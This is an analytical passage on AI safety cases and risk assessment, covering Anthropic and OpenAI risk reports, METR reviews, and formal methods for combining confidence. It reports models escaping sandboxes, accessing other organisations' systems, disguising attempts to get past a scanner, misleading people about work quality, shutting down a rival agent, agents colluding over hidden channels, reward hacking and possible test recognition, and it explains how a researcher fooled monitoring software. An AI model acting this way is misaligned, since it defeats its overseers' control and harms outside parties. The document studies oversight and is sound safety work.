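In February 2026 Anthropic again judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible", this time for Claude Opus 4.6 and threats that come largely from the model's own actions. METR (2026) agreed but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its reviewers were also more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a reviewer, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

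Anthropic revised the report after METR had seen it, and METR reviewed both versions. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the version it originally received.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of this argument in May. In the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR's reviewers wrote that they did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

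Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Those tests therefore no longer support an argument that the models lack the relevant abilities.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. METR had access to a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data.

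The August report's section on misalignment got a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the reasoning, but they can't establish whether the evidence is accurate or complete.

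According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic agreed in October to give six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic gave up its veto but kept the right to redact certain categories of information. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but objected that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

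### Eight claims about misalignment

The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has eight main claims. The report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. "Covert capabilities" are roughly the abilities a model would need to do harm unnoticed.

| Claim | Shortened wording | Place in the argument |
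|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | Supports several other claims |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Source of harm |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Source of harm |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Source of harm |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm of the kinds in claims 2 and 4 is likely to be mitigated | Safeguards |
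| 6 | Catastrophic harm of the kind in claim 3 is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Safeguards |
| 7 | Threat modelling is sufficient | Side-claim |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Source of harm |

The overall risk is low only if the risk from each of the four sources of harm is low. Claim 7 covers any source not among these four.

Claim 3 rests on four parallel lines of evidence. Experience with earlier Claude models and the alignment assessment (Anthropic's examination of the model itself) both suggest that unknown pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to produce misalignment and a review of how Anthropic trained the current models both suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely".

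Some invented numbers show how much this step depends on overlap. Let "unlikely" mean a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and "somewhat unlikely" a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. If each line starts from even odds and the four share no evidence, the combined odds are

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{64}$$

or a probability of about 1.5%. If the assessment of the new model repeats whatever mistakes people made about the earlier ones, those two lines count only once and the probability is about 6%. If all four lines rest on the same evidence, it is 20%. Somebody has to judge where in this range the truth lies, and more precise results within each line won't settle it.

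The safeguards in claim 6 can't make up for a large error here. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 60% chance, the probability of misalignment that the safeguards would fail to contain is 0.6% at the low end of the range and 8% at the high end.

In its progress report for June, METR (2026) describes a test of one of these safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring software. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

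That conclusion relies on models planning in writing that monitors can read. METR had questioned the reliability of this written reasoning in 2025. The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had exposed chains of thought to grading during training. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that this happened "quite a lot". If it taught a model to leave unwelcome thoughts out of its writing, it would weaken both the alignment assessment and the monitoring.

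### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic lists test recognition as a limitation of the August argument, saying its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also considers its methods for measuring recognition imperfect. Any rate it measures is therefore best read as a lower limit.

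Even an accurate rate would leave out something important. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 10% chance of being misaligned. A misaligned model gets caught in half of the tests it doesn't recognise and behaves perfectly in those it does. An aligned model always passes. The model then passes ten tests:

| How a misaligned model recognises tests | Chance that it passes all ten | Remaining chance that the model is misaligned |
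|---|---|---|
| It never does | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Each test has a 20% chance, independently | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| There is a 20% chance that it recognises all of them, and otherwise it recognises none | 20.1% | 2.2% |

The average recognition rate is 20% in both of the last two rows, but the remaining doubt is about thirty times greater in the last row. Ninety more clean tests would leave the doubt in that row at 2.2%. An evaluator needs to know whether recognition varies from test to test or whether some shared feature lets the model recognize all of them.

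Anthropic has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by starting scenarios from real internal transcripts and supporting them with realistic infrastructure. In the example, cutting the chance that a model recognises every test from 20% to 5% would reduce the remaining doubt from 2.2% to about 0.6%. A developer can claim this worthwhile gain only if it can tell how often models still recognise the new tests without saying so.

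Anthropic also intends to keep parallel lines of argument, so that its conclusion doesn't rest only on how a model behaves in tests. Evidence about training helps because a model can't change how it was trained by behaving well. The safeguards help less than they seem to, because Anthropic acknowledges that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers think. A model that behaves well in tests might then also know where the monitoring has gaps.

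Checks for sandbagging have a similar weakness. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model look for signs of it in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* objects that this relies on Opus 4.6 revealing the sandbagging in its visible thinking. If none of the 1,000 transcripts showed signs, that would support, with 95% confidence, a rate of visible signs below 0.3% in such transcripts, but it would put no limit on how often the model sandbags without visible signs.

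### The incidents disclosed in July

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth that the search had missed. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

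Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious. The search also found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it misses few. A search that catches 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

The four incidents are consistent with Anthropic's verdicts as worded. The company had claimed that its models posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe, and nobody has suggested that the incidents came close to one. Such a claim is also hard to refute, because almost anything short of a catastrophe is compatible with it.

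The supporting evidence holds up less well. The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR wrote its review in the following weeks and took some confidence from the lack of major incidents in public use. METR may still be right that there were none, since this incident happened in a private test. But Anthropic didn't find it until August, so a few weeks without reported incidents are weak evidence that none happened, unless people are likely to notice incidents quickly. If people would notice only a quarter of incidents in that time, a lack of reports is still 75% as likely when one has happened as when none has.

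Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and later retreated from this claim. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they carried on once there were signs that the systems were real.

By the end of August, Anthropic was also pointing to recklessness and motivated reasoning as possible problems with the models. In motivated reasoning, a model reinterprets contrary evidence to fit what it already believes. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports this, along with the company's admission that it should not have relied on a single layer of defence. The danger here was that a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may do real damage, whereas evaluators usually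 worry that a model will recognise a test and behave too well.

The same post is also relevant to the training evidence for claim 3. Anthropic had found faults in more than 10% of the environments it used for reinforcement learning, including some in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed such cheating, the model tried in simulations to escape its sandbox and attack other systems. It had not behaved as badly before that training, and neither did the released models. So Anthropic's ordinary training included environments that can produce severe misalignment, though apparently not enough of them to do so.

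### From "very low" to "low"

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to the behaviour of newer models in controlled tests. The report assessed Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. In some tests, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work, and in an experiment with competing agents, it shut down a rival. Results from cybersecurity tests also contributed to the higher rating.

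The new rating applies to different and more capable models, so it doesn't show that the old one was wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence might still support "very low". The February verdict had a limited scope, and the company was right to reassess once its models fell outside that scope.

Anthropic raised another risk rating because it had wrongly believed that a safeguard was on. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from outside contractors rating model answers bypassed the classifiers that should have screened it for biological dangers. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time, according to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*. Anthropic later searched the messages, found 1,197 conversations of possible concern and concluded that none had given anyone a significant advantage in developing a weapon, but it still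 raised the rating. A safety case that relied on these classifiers for all traffic would have contained a false leaf claim for eleven months, and tests of how well the classifiers worked would not have revealed it.

### The November paper on safety tests

On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations for building better safety tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing, "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." Anthropic warned that small design choices, such as the order of answers in a multiple-choice question, can change a result.

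This paper criticises single-prompt tests for missing gradual escalation. In Anthropic's example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has one AI model play the user and fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

This scoring treats a conversation as a chain. If each reply has a 1% chance of being inappropriate, independently of the others, a conversation of twenty replies goes wrong with a probability of

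$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

A single-prompt test measures only the first reply. A user who escalates step by step will probably raise the chance with every reply, so the figure could be higher.

Longer conversations don't keep a model from recognizing a test, because a simulated user may give it more clues. Anthropic also wants developers to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

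In the same paper, Anthropic notes that AI models that grade other models' answers can overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers and favour models from their own company. It recommends checking these graders against human experts. This advice applies to Anthropic's own work, since it used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and included Claude's review of the misalignment argument in the August report. In a separate benchmark, a model judging proposals for AI safety research agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time. Looking for break-ins is a different task, and Claude may be much better at it. Anthropic could test this by planting a few hundred simulated incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude finds.

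## OpenAI's layered safeguards and its safety cases for training

Unlike Anthropic, which found its incidents by searching old transcripts, OpenAI came across some of its own while employees were using a new model designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the model did things that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened its safeguards and then restored limited access.

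In one test, researchers told the model to post its results only on Slack. It instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, which should have kept it off the internet. Earlier models had stopped at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the method.

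### Short tests and long tasks

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something unwanted at each step of a task, independently of the other steps. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one unwanted act is 2%. Over 1,000 steps it is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

This alone is no reason to distrust short tests. A thousand tests of 20 steps each would reveal about twenty unwanted acts, from which an evaluator could calculate the 63%. The figure also assumes that the acts don't cluster. If the same number of acts all fell in one long task out of ten, the other nine would have none.

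Short tests underestimate risk when the risk per step rises during a task. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. If a model does nothing wrong in its first 100 steps and then has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each later step, a 1,000-step task will go wrong 59% of the time, but no number of 100-step tests will reveal the problem. The evaluator has to run full-length tasks that resemble real ones.

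How well a safeguard works also depends on how persistent the model is. If each attempt to escape a sandbox has an independent 1% chance of success, a model that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of escaping. A sandbox may have contained earlier models partly because they stopped trying. OpenAI therefore can't measure containment once and reuse the figure, since training that makes a model more persistent also makes it more likely to escape the same sandbox.

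Safeguards that check one action at a time are also weak against a model that keeps trying after it is blocked. In a second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and openly explained that it was doing so to get around the scanner. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it.

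To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, though OpenAI gave no counts, and it judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing resources, and failed. The replay is useful evidence about known failures, but it can't show how well the monitor would catch a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

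### The Hugging Face incident

A day after that post, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the company's explanation that the models were taking an internal test of cyber capabilities, with their usual refusals reduced for the test.

OpenAI's safety argument needed several safeguards working in parallel, but this test relied mostly on the sandbox. The other safeguards were monitoring and the models' own training. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals, and its monitoring had focused more on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work, than on evaluations like this one.

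The isolation between agents also failed. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the agents exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure and set up unauthorised communication channels. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The shared infrastructure was a common point of failure, like the single valve that feeds both pumps in a reactor.

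OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. METR thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to descriptions of the models as "rogue". She said the cause was faulty rewards on a task that OpenAI had told the models to do, and that few people understand the limits of sandboxes. If she is right, a developer can't dismiss such incidents by showing that its models have no hidden aims, because a model trying hard enough to get a good score may be enough to cause one.

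OpenAI tightened its rules in August, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and extended its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

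OpenAI also ran its expanded monitoring on a replay of the activity recorded in July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. That is a comfortable margin, but OpenAI built the system after it knew what had happened.

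### An alarm that didn't stop the run

A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run "did not stop automatically as expected", OpenAI wrote, and this caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Under the August rule, they should have paused it within half an hour unless they could show the alarm was false.

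Monitoring is a parallel line beside containment, but like the seven-day response in the cyber template, it is also a chain. Suppose that detecting the problem, deciding to act and stopping the run succeed with probabilities of 95%, 95% and 90%, each given that the previous step succeeded. The whole response then works with a probability of

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.81$$

A developer who tested only the monitor would report a 5% failure rate for a layer that fails 19% of the time. In September, the shutdown failed even though the monitor worked. The run would still have ended in time to prevent a breach that took 30 hours to develop, as July's did, but a faster agent would leave less time to resolve any confusion.

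OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November it announced Control Room, a central system that every research job must check with before getting output from a model. Once someone orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the system refuses all requests. Control Room addresses the step that failed in September, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to order a stop.

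### Evidence before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases the "aspirational north star", but acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposed evidence covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.

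For alignment training, the evidence would include reviews of the training data and checks for tasks that reward cheating. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and set the levels of recognition that would block further training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, as they had in Anthropic's training. For containment, developers would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with models taken from the training run and keep records that nobody can alter. For monitoring, they would need a system that catches a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour and pauses a run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

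That last rule wouldn't have stopped the September run, because somebody acknowledged the alert. A stricter rule would pause the run by default until a person had established that it was safe to continue.

Under the proposal, as 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the safety case's author would write a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and separately estimating the risk. The training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If a new problem later undermined the argument, OpenAI would pause every run that depended on it.

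Individual vetoes also work in parallel, since one sceptical reviewer is enough to stop a bad run. They give less protection if every reviewer reads the same document from the same team. The dissent could therefore add more than an extra reviewer would, if its author can look at evidence the training team left out.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the proposal would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried it out in full. But he doubted that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about relying on lists. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. This would provide more data, because blocked attempts are far more common than disasters, and it would show how often one layer stops what another missed.

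The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. But by 12 November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had called such cases an aspiration. Most of the approved cases are probably less thorough than the ones it described in September.

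### Judging the layers together

In its November account, OpenAI describes four layers of protection and three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and at each stage OpenAI judges "whether the combined protections are sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. An internal advisory group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

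During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees use the model, it may have access to the internet, company code and internal systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and other controls. But much of the evidence for that alignment comes from a model that had no live internet access, so it was gathered under different conditions from those in which OpenAI relies more on alignment.

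OpenAI has shown that a bad result on one layer can block a release. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, including honesty about its actions and staying within its permissions. The company didn't argue that monitoring would make up for this. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The September pause is stronger evidence of restraint because it put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, by the company's account in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

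To justify a combined judgement about containment and monitoring, OpenAI would have to estimate

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{containment fails}) \times P(\text{monitoring misses it} \mid \text{containment fails})$$

The second factor is the monitor's miss rate when containment has failed, not its overall miss rate. Suppose containment fails in 1% of runs and monitoring misses 10% of all misbehaviour. Multiplying these gives a joint failure rate of 0.1%. But a model that escapes a hardened sandbox may also be better than most at avoiding detection. If monitoring misses half of those cases, both layers fail in 0.5% of runs, five times the first estimate.

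The public evidence on the second factor is one real detection in September and one replay of the July incident. Even if these count as two independent successes out of two, they are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a system that catches only 22% of escapes. The count would also exclude any escape that nobody noticed.

OpenAI has published evidence of several kinds, with large gaps between them:

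| Evidence needed | Published | Apparently not published |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer works | A red-team exercise on containment, detection times, the 35-second limit | How often monitors miss problems or raise false alarms |
| The layers don't fail together | Accounts of individual incidents | How often monitoring misses a model that has beaten containment |
| The whole system works | The replay of the July incident | A surprise drill from escape to shutdown, a completed safety case |

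OpenAI may already have some of the missing data. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes an exercise in which OpenAI's strongest models attacked its containment. Staff could check whether the monitors raised an alarm for each successful attack. The share of these attacks that the monitors missed would directly estimate the second factor. CIOL notes that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

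OpenAI's growing use of AI in its safeguards is another reason to look for shared failures. Its strongest models test the sandboxes by attacking them, and other models review the reasoning and actions of the model in training. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon. Like the fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, these models may share blind spots. Tests with human attackers, or with models from another developer, would help show how much those blind spots overlap.

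РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that OpenAI said in December that fixed tests, observation of real use and attacks by AI auditors together give more convincing evidence than any one method. But an auditor's successful attack shows that a failure is possible, not how often it happens in normal use.

### Outside assessors

In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for outside assessments. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward attempts to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke such attempts, that models have made none during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. The claim about internal use depends on the one about detection.

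METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It recently stress-tested the monitors and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on a broader test. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. But Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors can't see internal Slack and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that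 it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* had presented six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The state and the company may be counting different things, so the two numbers don't necessarily conflict. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from either number until the two sides agree on what counts as an incident and OpenAI publishes how many runs it monitored.

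Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with access to safety case documentation. It plans a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how OpenAI uses evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model.

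## Methods for carrying uncertainty up to the final claim

At both Waymo and OpenAI, senior staff use their judgement to combine all the evidence into one final decision. Several formal methods could do part of that work. They differ in what experts must provide and in what the final number means.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes the risk that a safety case states from how much confidence readers should have in the case. Decision-makers can easily confuse the two. In the paper's example, a weather forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and forecasts like this have been wrong one time in 20, so confidence in the forecast is 95%. Barrett and colleagues write that our belief in a system's safety should depend on both the stated risk and the confidence in the case, but they don't say how.

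### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that combines the two. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $r$ the risk of catastrophe if it is sound, and $s$ the risk if it is flawed:

$$\text{total risk} = (1-f)\,r + f\,s$$

An expert who calculates a risk of one in a million has estimated only $r$. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is

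$$0.999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 11 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. If the expert refined the calculation and got one in a billion instead, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million.

The correction matters mainly when the calculated risk is very low. With the same chance of a flaw, a calculated risk of 10% would hardly change.

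A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many papers with serious errors are never retracted. In hospitals, where people have strong reasons to get the arithmetic right, 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. None of these rates comes from safety cases, which may get closer review than a typical paper but also contain more steps.

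Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is flawed by asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate and whether the calculations are correct. Errors can also arise when two pieces of work are connected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a Lockheed Martin program used imperial units and the NASA software connected to it expected metric ones.

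The risk if the argument is flawed is usually harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a reasonable starting point is the risk one would have estimated without the argument. In the example, lowering this estimate from 1% to 0.01% reduces the total risk from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. Experts could easily disagree by that much about the estimate for a new kind of AI model.

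Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is already tiny, extra uncertainty is more likely to raise it than lower it, because almost any other value is higher.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, both will then be flawed one time in a million. But if there is also a 0.01% chance that the same mistake ruins both, the chance that both fail rises to about one in ten thousand, roughly 100 times higher.

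In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, an imaginary developer wants to show that the yearly risk of a disaster with 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. If the developer's argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the risk in the case where it is flawed must be below one in 10,000. The developer would therefore need good reasons, apart from the safety case, to think that the risk was already low.

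### Conservative Bayesian bounds

In 2011 Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues avoided the hardest estimate by assuming the worst. Suppose an expert has confidence $1-x$ that a system fails on at most a fraction $y$ of demands, a demand being an occasion when the system has to act. If the expert is wrong, assume that the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

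$$x \times 1 + (1-x)\,y = x + y - xy$$

This is the flawed-argument formula with the risk after a flaw set to 100%. The expert needs to give only one claim and one confidence level, instead of a probability for every possible failure rate.

The price is a demand for very high confidence. An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands can support a failure probability of only about 1%, a hundred times the rate in the claim. To support a probability of one in 1,000 through the same claim, the expert needs

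$$x + (1-x) \times 0.0001 = 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.0009$$

or about 99.91% confidence. Claiming a still lower failure rate hardly helps. Even if the claim is that the system never fails, the expert must be 99.9% sure of it.

The assumption is often too harsh, since few faulty systems fail every time. If the expert were certain that the system would fail on at most a tenth of demands even if the claim were false, 99.1% confidence would be enough. But that certainty is also a strong assumption, and an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can make an AI safeguard fail on every attempt.

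Engineers can also combine prior confidence with testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain this with aircraft software, which may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running as long again without a failure. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion failure-free hours, or 115,000 years.

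Now suppose that engineers are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults. After the same clean test, the chance of an equally long run without failure is at least 98.7%, and the chance of a run ten times as long is at least 96.4%, whatever one assumes about the faults it might have. Most of this assurance comes from the engineers' prior confidence, which guaranteed at least a 95% chance of a run without failure before anyone tested the software.

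Bloomfield and Rushby add that a new aircraft doesn't need assurance for its whole lifetime on the first day. A few aircraft can fly for a few months, and their record then supports wider use. With this approach, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. AI developers also release models in stages, but they keep changing the models and attackers keep changing their methods, so past use is weaker evidence about future use than it is for aircraft.

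### Assurance 2.0 and the order of assessment

For aircraft software, the initial confidence has to come from evidence about design and verification. Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for organising that evidence. Its first requirement is logical: at each step of the argument, the sub-claims and the side-claim must together guarantee the claim above them. A step where they only suggest that claim is incomplete.

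Assessors then look for defeaters. They give each one its own small argument, which either refutes or upholds it. If they uphold it, the claim it challenges becomes unsupported, though not necessarily false. The developer must then change the system, change the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is small enough. The number of small doubts still matters, since ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable when a hundred would not.

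Assessors attach probabilities only after the argument has passed these checks. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to use the probabilities to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help most, but stress that the absolute values "carry little significance". The inputs are personal judgements, and simple rules for combining them, such as the product rule, can give odd results.

Numbers can also discourage people from thinking. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Words can be ambiguous, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently.

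In their newer method, the rule for combining confidences depends on how the sub-claims support the conclusion. Their example has three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the three sub-claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must be true, with unknown dependence | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | 76.1% |
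| Each covers a separate share of the cases (50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
| Each supports the same conclusion, with complete overlap | 90% |
| Each supports the same conclusion, independently | 99.7% |

The 76.1% figure also uses estimates of how likely each later sub-claim is if the earlier ones are true. The other results come from the same three confidences, so the choice of rule matters a lot. Raising every confidence by five percentage points would raise the independent chain's result only from 61% to 73%.

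When sub-claims cover separate shares of the risk, the weighted average of their confidences can be too high for the final claim. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. The confidences in the three sub-claims are 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%. That is a sensible estimate of the chance that the system copes with the next hazardous event. But people who call a system safe usually mean that it copes with all three kinds of event, and the chance of that can't exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest sub-claim.

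The rule for independent support can err in the other direction. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and that static analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. With 90% confidence in the side-claim that they are diverse enough, the method returns 89.5%, which is less than testing gives alone. A failure of independence doesn't make the tests worthless, however. If they still support 95% in that case, the overall confidence is

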